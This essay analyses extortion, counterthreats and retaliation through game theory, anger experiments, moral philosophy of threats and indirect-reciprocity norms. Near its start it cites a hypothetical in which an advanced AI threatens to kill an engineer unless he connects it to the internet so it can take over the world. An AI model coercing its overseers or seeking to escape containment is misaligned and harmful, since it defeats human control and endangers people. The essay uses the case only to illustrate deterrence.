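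Some retaliation needs no commitment because it also removes the danger. Baumann imagines an advanced AI system that demands that an engineer connect it to the internet. If he refuses, it will look for another way to take over the world, and it threatens to kill him if it succeeds. Baumann thinks the threat clearly fails if the engineer can destroy the system. The engineer would have good reason to do so whether or not he had promised to, although Baumann adds that someone might later restart a version of the same system, which could carry out the threat. Bob's button doesn't protect him in this way, because Alice's has already taken effect by the time he presses it.

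### Who is watching

Retaliating can also be worthwhile if other people are watching. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* considers how an audience affects both sides. He imagines an extortionist with twenty targets. If one refuses to pay, carrying out her threat might frighten the other nineteen into paying in full, so she may even hope that someone resists.

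This makes Bob worse off if he is one of the twenty. Without his button, striking him costs Alice $500, which she recovers if it persuades one more person to pay her $1,000. With his button, striking him costs her $2,500, so she has to persuade three. With nineteen other people watching, that may not be hard. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó and his co-authors modelled a similar situation, in which one long-lived player faces a series of short-lived ones. In their model, a corrupt judge has an incentive to give defendants who don't bribe her harsher sentences than they deserve, because doing so builds her reputation.

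The incentives are reversed when many potential extortionists face a single target, as when a government refuses to negotiate with terrorists. The target then has a reason to resist even at great cost, while each extortionist has nobody to impress by carrying out the threat. Armstrong was writing about refusal, but the reasoning extends to retaliation. Pressing the button costs Bob $1,000, which is worthwhile if it spares him more than one future demand of that size. (He would have to earn some money back first, since nobody extorts a man with nothing.)

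Armstrong finds the outcome much harder to predict when there are many extortionists and targets. An extortionist may attack or hold back for reasons unrelated to the person she is threatening.

Armstrong contrasts extortion with brinkmanship, his term for threatening to wreck a deal unless the other side offers better terms. A reputation for wrecking deals is bad for business because people can deal with someone else, but Alice's targets can't escape her by refusing to deal with her. Bob's reputation for retaliation should hurt him less than a reputation for wrecking deals would, since people who leave him alone have nothing to fear. This depends, however, on his neighbours agreeing with him about what counts as an attack.

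### Anger

Bob may also retaliate because he is furious. Battigalli (2025), in *Threats and Anger*, presents a model that he developed with Martin Dufwenberg and Alec Smith, in which anger comes from disappointed expectations. A person's frustration is the gap between the money she expected and the most she can still get. When she decides what to do, she maximises

her own money − *θ* × her frustration × the other person's money,

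where *θ* measures how prone she is to anger. A frustrated person will therefore pay to hurt someone, and the more frustrated she is, the more she will pay.

*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) applies this to threats. In one version of its game, the first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or grab. If she grabs, the second player can accept $3 and leave her with $17, or punish her so that both get nothing. A second player who expected $13 and can now get at most $3 has a frustration of 10. Accepting is worth 3 − 170*θ* to him and punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if *θ* is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If he had expected her to grab, he would not be frustrated and would take the $3.

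His threat can become credible by changing what he expects, even though it changes nobody's monetary payoffs. Suppose he tells her that he will punish a grab, and he thinks she believes him. He now expects her to share, so he will be angry if she doesn't, and his anger will make him carry out the threat. In another equilibrium, both players expect her to grab no matter what he says, so her grabbing doesn't frustrate him and his threat is empty.

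By the same formula, anger can support Alice's extortion as well as Bob's retaliation. If Bob refused because he believed Alice was bluffing, he expected to keep $10,000 and now has nothing. He will pay $1,000 to destroy $2,000 of Alice's money if his *θ* is above 1/20,000. Before she strikes, Alice is only $1,000 short of what she expected, but her button does far more damage for its cost. If she ignores Bob's button, she will press hers if her *θ* is also above 1/20,000, though the exact match is a coincidence of the numbers. Bob's counterthreat still helps, because if Alice is certain that he will retaliate, she will strike only if her *θ* is above 1/4,400, more than four times the earlier threshold.

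Dufwenberg and colleagues tested their model on 294 participants in 16 laboratory sessions. Each person kept the same role for 20 rounds and played with a randomly chosen partner each time. In half of the sessions, the second player could send the first player a free-form message of up to 140 characters. Half of the games had an extra stage, in which the first player had to grab twice and the second player could write only after the first grab. The cost of punishing varied from $1 to $5.

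First players shared in 58% of games when messages were possible and in 41% when they were not. Just over half of the messages contained a threat, and these seem to have done most of the work:

| | First player shared | Second player punished, if the first had grabbed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple game, after a threat | 66% | 43% |
| Simple game, after another message | 46% | 18% |
| Game with extra stage, after a threat | 55% | 43% |
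| Game with extra stage, after another message | 34% | 23% |

Threats deterred people, and players who made threats punished more often than players who didn't. But when the first player ignored a threat, the second still backed down more than half the time.

People chose whether to threaten, so the table doesn't prove that threatening made anyone more willing to punish. In a survey, those who threatened more also described themselves as more willing to punish unfairness. The overall rate of punishment after a grab was about 30% with or without messages, as one would expect if messages only revealed who would punish anyway. Dufwenberg and colleagues reply that this figure covers only the games in which deterrence failed. Across all games, second players reported a higher average likelihood of punishing when they could send messages. Second players who expected the first player to share were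 also more likely to punish a grab, which the anger model predicts but a theory based only on money doesn't.

Second players who could send messages punished about half of all grabs when punishment cost $1, but only about a fifth when it cost $5 and destroyed $15. Bob's button is a worse bargain than the $5 punishment, since it destroys only $2 for every $1 he spends. If he retaliated a fifth of the time, Alice would expect striking to cost her $900, and her *r*₁ would still be slightly above 1. But laboratory stakes are tiny by comparison, and losing their life savings would presumably make people angrier.

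The players also started with no claim to the money. The threat "grab and I will punish you" is retaliatory if the default is that the first player shares, but closer to extortion if the default is that she grabs. The experiment is therefore evidence that people sometimes carry out costly threats, but not that they do so more often when they are in the right.

*Threats* (2019), an earlier draft by the same researchers, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, describes less encouraging evidence. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) found in a bargaining experiment that people tended to keep their promises but not to carry out their threats. They saw only nine threats. Five of the threateners had a chance to follow through, and only one did. In another experiment, threats raised contributions to a common pool, but they became less effective with repetition.

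Anger has other drawbacks as a deterrent. It fades. Battigalli cites evidence that people are less likely to hurt someone at their own expense if they have to wait first, so an extortionist who can stay out of reach for a few weeks may have less to fear. Angry people can also hurt the wrong person. In the simplest version of the model, frustrated people lash out at whoever is available, and Battigalli cites a study that found more domestic violence after home football teams lost unexpectedly. In more refined versions, people blame only those who caused the disappointment, or those who meant to cause it. Which version fits best is unsettled, and Battigalli acknowledges that the simplest one does not explain well how unlucky losers behave.

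The other side also has to notice the anger in time. PsyPost's *Angry faces back up verbal threats, making them seem more credible* describes an online bargaining experiment with 870 participants on threats to walk away from a deal. The researchers reasoned that people find facial expressions hard to control, so an angry face is better evidence of what someone will do than words are.

### Punishing the threat itself

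Even if Alice believes Bob's counterthreat, it doesn't hurt her if he pays, because he would retaliate only if she carried out her threat. The same is true of a sanction from neighbours who punish only the final harm. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann mentions that the target could instead punish the threat itself, even if the extortionist doesn't carry it out.

Suppose Alice loses *m* dollars for making a threat and a further *x* dollars for carrying it out. If Bob pays with probability *p*, her expected gain from threatening him is

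$1,000 × *p* − ($500 + *x*) × (1 − *p*) − *m*.

When Bob is sure to pay, only *m* matters, and anything above $1,000 deters the extortionist, as with the neighbours' sanction. If Bob used his button this way, she would collect his $1,000, lose $2,000 and end with $9,000. An uncertain penalty has to be larger, for example above $4,000 if she escapes it three times out of four.

Bob might still prefer to wait. If he presses his button as soon as Alice threatens him, she can still press hers, and a punishment she has already suffered gives her no reason to hold back. Striking would again cost her only $500, so her old $600 contract would be enough to make her do it. Bob needs a further penalty in reserve, or he has to promise to spare her if she withdraws the threat at once. Punishing a threat also costs him $1,000, as much as she was asking for. A legal system has reason to penalize both making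 threats, to discourage people from starting, and carrying them out, to discourage those who have started from going further.

*Threats and criminal deterrence in several dimensions* argues that the law can also make extortion less attractive by making it hard to believe the extortionist's implicit promise not to come back for more. If the penalty for repeating a threat after the victim has submitted is low, victims will expect a second demand and be less willing to meet the first, so offenders will issue fewer threats. In Baumann's terms, this raises *r*₂. If Bob expects that paying will lead to five demands of $1,000, his *r*₂ goes from 0.11 to 1. The article recommends caution, which seems wise, since victims who pay anyway would be treated worse than before.

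In *Extortion*, Konrad and Skaperdas (1998) modelled gangs that extort shops and found that the gangs may become more active when police protection increases.

### Escalation

The extortionist can make counterthreats too. Suppose a man threatens to punch a stranger on the nose unless the stranger gives him a dollar. The stranger says he will kill the man's goldfish unless the man withdraws his threat. The man says he will kill the stranger's mother unless the stranger withdraws that threat. The stranger then threatens to wipe out the man's entire people, the man threatens to destroy the universe, and the stranger hands over the dollar.

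The target pays because a dollar is almost nothing compared with the universe, so *r*₂ is close to zero and even a tiny chance that the man means it is enough. The reason to doubt the threat is *t*, since someone who destroys the universe also destroys himself and everything he cares about, which hurts him about as much as it hurts his target. Each threat in the chain is more frightening than the one before, but the last is also much harder to believe.

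Every reply in the chain responds to a threat rather than an act. "Withdraw that or I will kill your goldfish" makes a new demand, which the other man can treat as a new provocation. If the stranger had just said, "If you punch me, I will punch you," he would have demanded only to be left alone. The other man could still have escalated, but it would have been harder for him to claim that he was the one retaliating.

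A very large counterthreat also gives little protection against small harms. Schwarz and Sonin make a similar point about all-or-nothing threats, quoting Henry Kissinger's surprise that the United States had never turned its nuclear superiority into political advantage. Bob has the same problem if Alice can destroy his money $100 at a time. Spending $1,000 to answer a $100 loss is a bad trade for him, so she may doubt that he will do it until most of his money is gone.

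One of Baumann's two warnings about preparing counterthreats is that it can look exactly like preparing to extort. Bob may say that his button is purely defensive, but Alice sees only a button that destroys her money. By Baumann's cut-offs, an extortionist's demand has to be above the cost of carrying out the threat and below half the harm it does, so a threat is useful for extortion only if it does more than twice as much harm as it costs. Bob's $2,000 button, which costs him $1,000 to press, falls just short of this. But the $5,000 button he would need to rule out every demand from Alice would be well suited to extorting her if it still cost him only $1,000 to press. A button that ruled out all her demands and was useless for extortion would have to cost him at least $3,000 to press, which would make him even less likely to press it.

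Baumann also warns that willingness to use counterthreats can escalate a conflict and lead to outcomes that are especially bad for both sides. A failed threat destroys $10,500 when only Alice has a button and $13,500 when Bob is certain to retaliate. His counterthreat therefore reduces the expected destruction only if it makes failed threats at least two-ninths less common, and the more his button destroys, the more failures the counterthreat has to prevent.

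## Whether the moral case against threats covers retaliatory threats

Even if Bob's counterthreat would deter Alice, it might be wrong for him to make it. He is threatening to destroy $2,000 of her money once his own savings are gone for good. Philosophers have several explanations of what is wrong with threatening people, and these lead to different verdicts on Bob. Philosophers also disagree about whether someone who is permitted to make a threat is permitted to carry it out.

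### Threatening to do wrong

Perhaps a threat is wrong simply because the threatened act is wrong. A boss may threaten to fire an employee who hands in his reports late, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if he would much rather lose the tyres than the job. White uses this example in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* to show that the moral status of the threatened act can matter by itself, since the objectionable threat is the one to do less harm.

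Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, states the principle that if it is wrongful to do something, it is wrongful to threaten to do it. He finds that the legal scholar Mitchell Berman states it most openly. Sachs (2013), in *Why coercion is wrong when it's wrong*, goes further and argues that wrongful coercion is just a conditional threat to do wrong. He thinks the effect on the target is irrelevant, because any explanation based on the target's freedom would also condemn innocent warnings and offers. If a stranger truthfully tells Bob that Alice will press her button unless he pays, the news limits his choices as much as her own threat would, but the stranger has done nothing wrong. Sachs thinks threatening is wrong because, by announcing that she will do something wrong, the threatener gives herself a motive to intend it.

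On this view, Bob may threaten to press his button if he would be entitled to press it, whether as punishment or to protect himself. If pressing it would be pure spite, his threat is wrong for the same reason as Alice's. Whether a retaliatory threat is permissible therefore depends on whether the retaliation itself would be, and a separate theory is needed to settle that.

Anderson thinks the principle fails as an explanation. Picking pockets is wrong, but someone who announces that he will pick your pocket mostly helps you protect your wallet. A defender can reply that the principle only covers threats that put real pressure on someone. Anderson answers that whatever creates the pressure must then be part of the explanation.

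Bluffs are a further difficulty for Sachs's account. If Bob falsely tells Alice that a neighbour is going to attack her, he has lied to her, but if he falsely says that he will attack her himself, he may have committed an assault, even though he doesn't intend to harm her in either case. Sachs could say that a bluffer also gives himself a motive to do what he has announced, but this doesn't explain why Alice in particular has a complaint.

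Anderson suggests instead that a threatener uses a kind of power over the target. The power may come from a weapon, or from what similar people have done in the past, which is why a mugger seldom has to prove he is serious. People usually deserve protection from those who are able and willing to harm them. Bob also uses power over Alice, so Anderson's account does not automatically exempt him. But she can escape that power by leaving his money alone, and it is hard to see why she should be protected from it.

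### Making the target responsible

White thinks threats are wrong because of what they do to the target's choice. Everyone is responsible for making sure their own conduct is permissible. A mugger who demands your wallet at gunpoint refuses this responsibility and leaves you to prevent the shooting by paying. She still has a duty not to shoot, but you can no longer decide what to do with your money without considering whether she will. White thinks this is easier to see if she threatens to shoot a bystander. You could then be criticized for keeping your wallet without considering the bystander, even though you should not have had to make that choice.

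This also answers Sachs's point about warnings. A stranger who warns you about the mugger leaves you with the same problem, but he isn't refusing any responsibility of his own.

Alice has made the safety of Bob's savings depend on whether he pays her, when it ought to depend on her own respect for his property. If Bob would have no right to press his button, he is similarly making her responsible for preventing a wrong that he would do. But White's objection is strongest when a threat interferes with an otherwise permissible choice, because people need to be able to make such choices expecting others to respect their rights. Alice has a much weaker claim than Bob to decide without interference, because he is allowed to keep his money and she is not allowed to destroy it.

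White does not fully exempt threats that prevent wrongdoing. Suppose a man is tempted to cheat on his wife, and a friend tries to stop him by threatening to cheat on her own husband, whom the man is fond of. White thinks there is still a presumption against her threat, but that her reasons for preventing the affair may outweigh it once gentler methods have failed. If Bob had no right to retaliate, he would be in the friend's position, but stopping Alice from destroying everything he owns seems a good enough reason to outweigh the presumption.

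Even someone who threatens a permissible act can act wrongly by making the wrong demand. In another of White's examples, Red knows that Gold is having an affair, and it is permissible for him to tell her spouse. Red does wrong if he demands money for his silence, but demanding that she confess isn't objectionable in the same way. Exposing the affair would hurt two people, so Red ought to decide whether there are good enough reasons for it. Gold's refusal to confess is relevant to that decision, but her refusal to pay isn't. By the same reasoning, Alice's attack is relevant to whether Bob should harm her, but Bob's refusal to hand over $1,000 is no reason for her to destroy his savings.

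White's account therefore distinguishes Alice from Bob, but not by whether a threat is meant to make someone pay or make them desist. A lender who threatens to sue unless the borrower repays is demanding payment, and normally does nothing wrong. White's paper opens with a bully who tells a man to stay out of Malibu or be sorry. She only wants him to desist, but she wrongs him because he has every right to go there.

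Some other accounts that focus on the target's choice don't exempt retaliation. White discusses the philosopher A.J. Julius, who objects, roughly, to getting people to act by giving them new reasons instead of helping them act on reasons they already have. Alice already has good reason not to destroy Bob's savings, but his threat works by giving her a different one, so on this view Bob is in the wrong too. White replies that this view would also make it wrong for a basketball coach to make players run laps when they are late for practice. Anyone who thinks the coach does nothing wrong needs a different reason to condemn Bob.

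### The right of self-protection

None of this settles whether Bob may actually press his button. Quinn (1985), in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish*, tried to derive a right to punish from the right to protect oneself by making threats.

Quinn imagined a machine that detects attacks and automatically harms the attacker. Everybody knows about it, and nobody can switch it off once it is running. It makes attacks less likely and harms only those who attack anyway. Quinn argued that people may protect themselves with such a machine, within limits, and that using it is morally equivalent to threatening punishments and then carrying them out themselves. If he is right, Bob may wire his button so that pressing Alice's button sets it off, and he may also press it by hand after she presses hers.

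Farrell, in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, objects that setting up the machine takes one decision, whereas making and carrying out a threat takes two. He imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom threatens to kill the other if he attacks. The other attacks anyway, fails, and then has such a complete change of heart that he will certainly never harm anyone again. Setting up a machine that would have killed him may have been permissible, but Farrell thinks that only an appeal to what the man deserves could justify killing him now. Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, adds that people who install the machine merely foresee the harm it will do, while people who punish intend it.

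Both objections apply to Bob. A machine would make his counterthreat credible, because it would leave him no later choice. Without the machine, he needs a reason to carry out the counterthreat that still holds after Alice has struck.

Deterring other people might be such a reason, but it raises Kant's objection that punishing one person to influence others uses that person merely as a means. Quinn accepted this objection to punishing an aggressor solely to deter others, which is partly why he needed the argument from threats. In *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, Otsuka (1996) replies that Quinn didn't need to concede this. He argues that the right of self-protection Quinn relied on already justifies punishing an aggressor to deter others, and that third parties, including the state, may do so on behalf of people who need protection. *The Permissibility of Deterrence* disputes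 the Kantian objection itself. It argues that the central idea in Kant's formula is treating people as ends, which is compatible with deterrence when interpreted through John Rawls's "original position", in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be.

Farrell relies on the principle that when someone's wrongdoing forces another person to choose between harming the wrongdoer and suffering harm, justice allows that person to harm the wrongdoer, as long as the harms are roughly proportionate. This covers ordinary self-defence, but it can also cover retaliation. If bystanders see Alice destroy Bob's savings and get away with it, they may be more willing to attack Bob themselves. Alice's attack has then forced Bob to choose between harming her and living in greater danger than before.

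If Alice and Bob are alone and will never meet again, sparing her puts him in no further danger, and the principle doesn't permit him to press his button. It may permit him to press it if others are watching and he has a future to protect. These are also the conditions under which retaliating could be in Bob's interest, so on Farrell's view his permission to retaliate is likely to coincide with a selfish reason to do so.

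An earlier threat can extend this permission. Suppose the principle by itself would allow a victim to lock up her attacker for six months, but she had threatened two years, and nothing less is likely to stop him from attacking again. Farrell thinks she may lock him up for two years. The attacker can object that she staked her own credibility by making the threat, so she is partly responsible for her predicament. Farrell replies that if decent people were allowed to make such threats but never to carry them out, they would have little protection left after the first attacker ignored a threat.

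This reply would permit very large threats if nothing else limited them. Farrell applies the limits of self-defence, so what a person may threaten depends on how serious the offence is. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Finkelstein (1999) argues against Quinn that it is permissible to kill a man to stop him from committing rape, even though death is too severe a punishment for rape. This argument also casts doubt on Farrell's limit.

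Cogley defends a similar principle against the charge that it would allow punishing the innocent. In the example, a state could threaten criminals' children as well as the criminals, and this would spare five innocent people for every child it harmed. Cogley replies that the principle allows people to shift harm only onto the person whose wrongdoing made that harm unavoidable. The police negotiator may therefore threaten the hostage-taker but not the hostage-taker's mother, however well that might work.

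The legal philosopher Larry Alexander took a much more permissive view in a 1980 essay, which Finkelstein discusses. He held that it is permissible to make any threat against a wrongful act, and to carry it out, if the wrongdoer has had notice of the threat. He accepted that his view would allow a town to set up a machine gun to fire on people who trespassed on the courthouse lawn. Most people would take that example as a reason to reject the view.

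Alexander (2012), in *Can Self-Defense Justify Punishment?*, criticises a later attempt by the philosopher Victor Tadros to extend self-defence to punishment. He argues, among other things, that Tadros can't account for punishing inchoate crimes, which stop short of the harm the criminal intends. Anyone who wants to punish extortionists just for making threats may face the same difficulty.

### Threatening more than one may do

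Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, argued that it can be right to intend an act that would be wrong to perform. His main example is a nuclear power that believes only a sincere intention to retaliate can deter its rival from attacking. It can't rely on bluffing, because the truth might leak out. Retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might wipe out the human race. But forming the intention would very probably prevent the attack, in which case nobody would die.

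Most people accept what Kavka called the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. He thought the principle seems obvious because an intention usually matters only through the act it leads to. But an intention to retaliate that is meant to deter has effects of its own, and if it works, there is never an occasion to retaliate. His argument also assumes that when enormous harm is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences. This assumption applies only if doing otherwise would probably lead to serious injustice and the risk of their doing something inherently evil is small.

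The argument has odd consequences. A rational and morally good person can't form the intention, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. So it might be right for her to corrupt herself, for example by trying to become someone who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives. One objection is that it would be better for her to bluff. Kavka replies that she could try to corrupt herself and bluff in the meantime. He adds that some people or nations may already be corrupt enough to have the intention, and that it might then be wrong for them to reform.

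Reichberg and Syse reject this in *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, arguing that anyone who sincerely makes a threat must be prepared to carry it out, so a conditional intention to do wrong is itself wrong, though much less so than the act. They also warn that the preparations needed to make such a threat believable increase the chance that someone will carry it out. Kavka can include that risk in his calculation, but it may be large enough to change the result.

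Kavka's argument matters little in Bob's case, because he stands to lose $10,000 and his retaliation would harm only Alice. It matters more for threats that would hurt bystanders. It would also be awkward to build into a norm, because an attacker who knows the norm forbids carrying out a threat has a reason not to believe the threat.

Finkelstein looks for cases in which an earlier threat makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise be wrong, such as police shooting a fleeing suspect who has ignored a warning. She suggests judging the threat and its execution as a single plan. If the plan was good and circumstances are as the threatener foresaw, the threatener should carry it out without reconsidering that step in isolation. One objection is that a failed threat has brought no benefit, so carrying it out only makes the threatener worse off. Finkelstein replies that the threatener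 did receive a better chance of deterring the other person, and that a chance is worth something, as a lottery ticket is even if it loses.

The cost still has to be worth paying. In her example, Abigail threatens to reveal Burt's affair if he applies for a job that she wants:

- Deterring him is worth $1,000 to her, and the threat lowers the chance that he applies from 80% to 60%. Its expected benefit is therefore $200.
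- Carrying out the threat would cost her $300. Before she makes it, there is a 60% chance that she will have to, so its expected cost is $180.

The threat looks worthwhile in advance, since $200 is more than $180. But Finkelstein compares the $200 with the full $300, because Abigail will face that amount when she decides whether to follow through. By this stricter test, she shouldn't make the threat.

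Deterring Alice from striking is worth $10,000 to Bob, and retaliating would cost him $1,000, so his counterthreat passes if it lowers the chance that she strikes by more than ten percentage points. This test shows only whether the threat is in his interest. Finkelstein's moral version weighs moral costs and benefits in the same way, though she admits that nobody can measure them precisely. Counting everyone's money, deterring Alice would save $10,500 and retaliating would destroy $3,000. If everyone's money counted equally and nothing else mattered, the threat would have to lower the chance of a strike by more than about 29 points to pass.

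Finkelstein tentatively suggests using mutual advantage to decide which plans are morally good, since everyone might benefit from living under a practice that sometimes harms individuals who ignore its threats. She ends by wondering whether mutual advantage is enough to justify violence that would otherwise be wrong.

### The average agent

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann suggests that people judge a practice by its effect on the average agent, which is also an appeal to mutual advantage. He offers this mainly to explain people's attitudes, but it can also be used to argue for a norm that condemns extortion and permits retaliation.

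Extortion is bad on average because payments only transfer money, while failed threats destroy it. If Alice has committed herself to her threat and one such threat in ten fails, she gains $850 on average and Bob loses $1,900. Someone equally likely to be Alice or Bob would therefore lose an average of $525 each time. But someone who expected to be the extortionist in more than about seven cases out of ten would be better off if the practice continued.

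Baumann recognises this. He says agents have an interest in making threats less feasible as long as they are uncertain enough about which side of future threats they will be on. An agent who is sure she will never be a target has no such interest. One could ask her to choose a rule as if she didn't know her position, but she needs a reason to accept that request. Baumann thinks some agents might have one. An "updateless" agent follows the policy that would have seemed best before she learned her own situation. If she also believes that other agents' decisions are strongly correlated with hers, she might refuse to extort even when she could profit from it. For everyone else, the request is a moral demand for impartiality that self-interest no longer supports.

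Baumann sometimes writes of "most agents" instead of the average agent, but most agents can be better off when the average agent is not. If ninety-nine neighbours force Bob to give them $9,900, nearly everything he has, and share it equally, each of them gains $100. Most people are then better off, but the average is unchanged.

Baumann claims more cautiously that retaliation *can* ensure cooperation, and mentions tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move in a repeated game. The harm from any retaliation that people carry out counts against this benefit. Bob's button, for example, reduces total destruction only if it makes failed threats at least two-ninths less common. Whether retaliation deters that many attacks probably varies from one group to another.

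The argument from the average agent also fails to rule out harming innocent people. Harming one criminal's child to spare five other innocent people would make the average person safer. Baumann's remark that retaliation should be proportionate limits how much harm people may do, but not whom they may harm. His argument supports having some practice of retaliation, but confining it to wrongdoers still requires a principle like Farrell's.

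Of the views considered here, only Alexander's early one exempts retaliation fully, on condition of notice, and only Julius's principle gives it no exemption. The others exempt it within limits:

| View | May Bob make the counterthreat? | May he carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Berman, Sachs | Only if carrying it out would be permissible | Needs a separate theory |
| White | Yes if carrying it out would be permissible, otherwise only for strong reasons | Needs a separate theory |
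| Quinn | Yes, within the limits of self-protection | Yes, within the same limits |
| Farrell | Yes, if it is proportionate and aimed only at the wrongdoer | Only if sparing Alice would leave him less safe |
| Kavka | Yes to prevent a catastrophe, even if carrying it out would be wrong | Not if it would be wrong |
| Finkelstein | Only if the expected benefit exceeds the full cost of carrying it out | Yes, on the same condition |
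| Baumann | Yes, if the practice helps the average agent | Yes, on the same condition |

### Compelling and deterring

Most of these views depend on knowing who has done wrong, which is often what the parties are fighting about. Schelling's distinction between compellent and deterrent threats might avoid the problem. A compellent threat is meant to make someone do something, and a deterrent threat is meant to keep someone from starting something. Alice's demand for money is compellent, as is the child's tantrum. Bob's counterthreat is deterrent, as is the resistance a thief can expect from the woman with the purse.

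Reichberg and Syse hold compelling threats to a higher standard of justification than deterrent threats because compelling threats are likely to result in some of the threatened harm. Someone who makes a deterrent threat can wait, and if the other side does nothing, nobody gets hurt. A compelling threat needs a deadline, and the threatener often has to start inflicting harm and increase it until the target gives in.

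An observer can also often tell whether a threat demands a change without knowing who started the quarrel. In 1962 both superpowers could describe their threats as retaliation, but the American threat was plainly a compelling one, because it demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles. The distinction between deterrent and compelling threats is therefore easier to apply than the word "retaliation", but it is a poor guide to who is in the right. The Malibu bully and Abigail both make deterrent threats, while a victim who threatens to call the police unless a thief returns her bicycle makes a compelling one. A norm that condemned only compelling threats would protect people who had already taken what they wanted.

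Reichberg and Syse combine the distinction with other conditions, including that the target must have done something wrong, or shown signs of planning it, that could merit the threatened response. They criticise Donald Trump's 2017 "fire and fury" warning to North Korea on this ground. His threat was deterrent and responded to North Korean threats, but he threatened to attack if North Korea merely made further threats, and they argue that words alone can't be just cause for massive military strikes.

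This is a problem for anyone who wants to punish extortionists for making threats. Such a penalty is the only kind that hurts Alice when Bob pays. A fine is far milder than a military strike, and a fine of slightly more than $1,000 doesn't seem excessive for threatening to destroy $10,000. But if Alice will probably escape punishment, the fine has to be much larger to deter her, and a much larger fine is harder to defend as a response to words.

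## Norms that excuse justified retaliation, and the limits they set

Bob may lose his good reputation for pressing his button, even if he was entitled to press it. If the neighbours notice only that he destroyed $2,000 of Alice's money, some of them will stop dealing with him, and the next person who could punish an extortionist will have one more reason not to. A norm against hurting people can therefore weaken its own enforcement unless it makes an exception for hurting wrongdoers.

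Biologists and economists have studied a simpler version of this problem in models of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. Indirect reciprocity relies on what *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* calls a group's "collective memories", whereas direct reciprocity relies on each person's own memory of how somebody treated them. In the standard model, two members of a large population meet at random, and one of them, the donor, can give something up to provide the other, the recipient, with a larger benefit. Everyone else then decides whether the donor is in good or bad standing. People help only those in good standing, and refusing help is the only sanction.

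### Image scoring and standing

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, proposed a rule for judging donors. Helping improves a person's image and refusing damages it, whoever the recipient is. They found that this rule can support cooperation if the chance of knowing a recipient's image is greater than the cost of helping divided by the benefit. But the rule makes no exception for sanctions, so someone who refuses to help a notorious cheat damages her own image.

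The economist Robert Sugden had earlier described a rule that excuses justified refusals to help. As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains it, people start in good standing and lose it if they fail to help someone else in good standing. Refusing to help someone who has lost good standing does not affect the refuser's own standing.

Suppose helping costs the donor 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, give a formula for the value of a good reputation, and for simple rules like these it comes to 3. Each judgement replaces the one before, so a reputation lasts until its owner is next a donor. On average she will be a recipient once before then, and she will receive 3 if she is in good standing and nothing if she isn't. Her choices are therefore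 worth the following:

| The recipient's standing | The donor's choice | Worth to her under image scoring | Worth to her under standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Help | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Good | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | Help | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Bad | Refuse | 0 | 3 |

Under image scoring, a self-interested donor helps everyone, including cheats. Once all donors do this, people in bad standing get as much help as anyone else, so nobody has a reason to give up 1 unit of payoff to keep a good reputation. Under the standing rule, a donor does best by refusing to help cheats and helping everyone else, so the sanction survives.

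Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) argued that image scoring has an underlying flaw, because a donor has reason to care about her own score but not the recipient's. They used a more complicated population than Nowak and Sigmund had, and found that standing was better at establishing cooperation. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, concluded that image scoring can't support indirect reciprocity once people make mistakes, while standing can. Mistakes matter because when everyone always helps, nobody is ever in bad standing and the two rules lead to the same judgments. When someone occasionally refuses by accident, donors have to decide whether to help that person.

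### The eight stable norms

In *How should we define goodness?*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004) paired each way of acting with each way of judging and searched all 4,096 combinations for those that keep cooperation high and are evolutionarily stable. A combination is evolutionarily stable if a few people who act differently do worse than everyone else, so that their behaviour doesn't spread. Only eight met both conditions, and researchers now call them the "leading eight".

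Under all eight norms, observers approve of helping a person in good standing and disapprove of refusing one. They also excuse retaliation, approving when a person in good standing refuses to help someone in bad standing. Ohtsuki and Iwasa explain this refusal as a sanction. Glynatsi and colleagues point out that under each norm, people in bad standing can always recover by helping someone in good standing.

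The eight differ on three questions, which all concern dealings with people in bad standing. The table gives the verdict on the person acting.

| Norm | In good standing, helps someone in bad standing | In bad standing, helps someone in bad standing | In bad standing, refuses someone in bad standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| Consistent Standing | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | Good |
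| L4 (no name) | Good | Bad | Good |
| L5 (no name) | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern Judging | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Staying | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Judging | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The last column matters if Bob has extorted others. Four of the norms excuse a sanction no matter who imposes it, and four excuse it only when the person imposing it is in good standing. Under the stricter four, Bob can't win approval by sanctioning Alice.

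A harder question about the first column is whether observers should only tolerate sanctions or also look down on people who are kind to wrongdoers. Either works in the helping game. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, got a different answer from a much wider range of games. They tested 1,048,576 combinations of a way of acting and a way of judging, in every two-player game of a standard kind where mutual cooperation is best for the pair. These included stag hunts, in which each player does best by doing whatever the other does.

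The four norms that approve of helping people in bad standing are vulnerable in stag hunts, where a few people who cooperate with everybody can spread at the expense of those who sanction. To prevent this, observers have to treat undeserved cooperation as a fault. Alice's neighbours, for example, would have to disapprove of anyone who kept trading with her as if nothing had happened.

Peña and colleagues found that in all the most stable and cooperative combinations, observers approve of exactly those people who act as the observers themselves would, at least when the other player is also following the rule. Among the leading eight, only Stern Judging and Consistent Standing have this feature. Image scoring lacks it because its followers refuse to cooperate with cheats but think less of others for doing the same.

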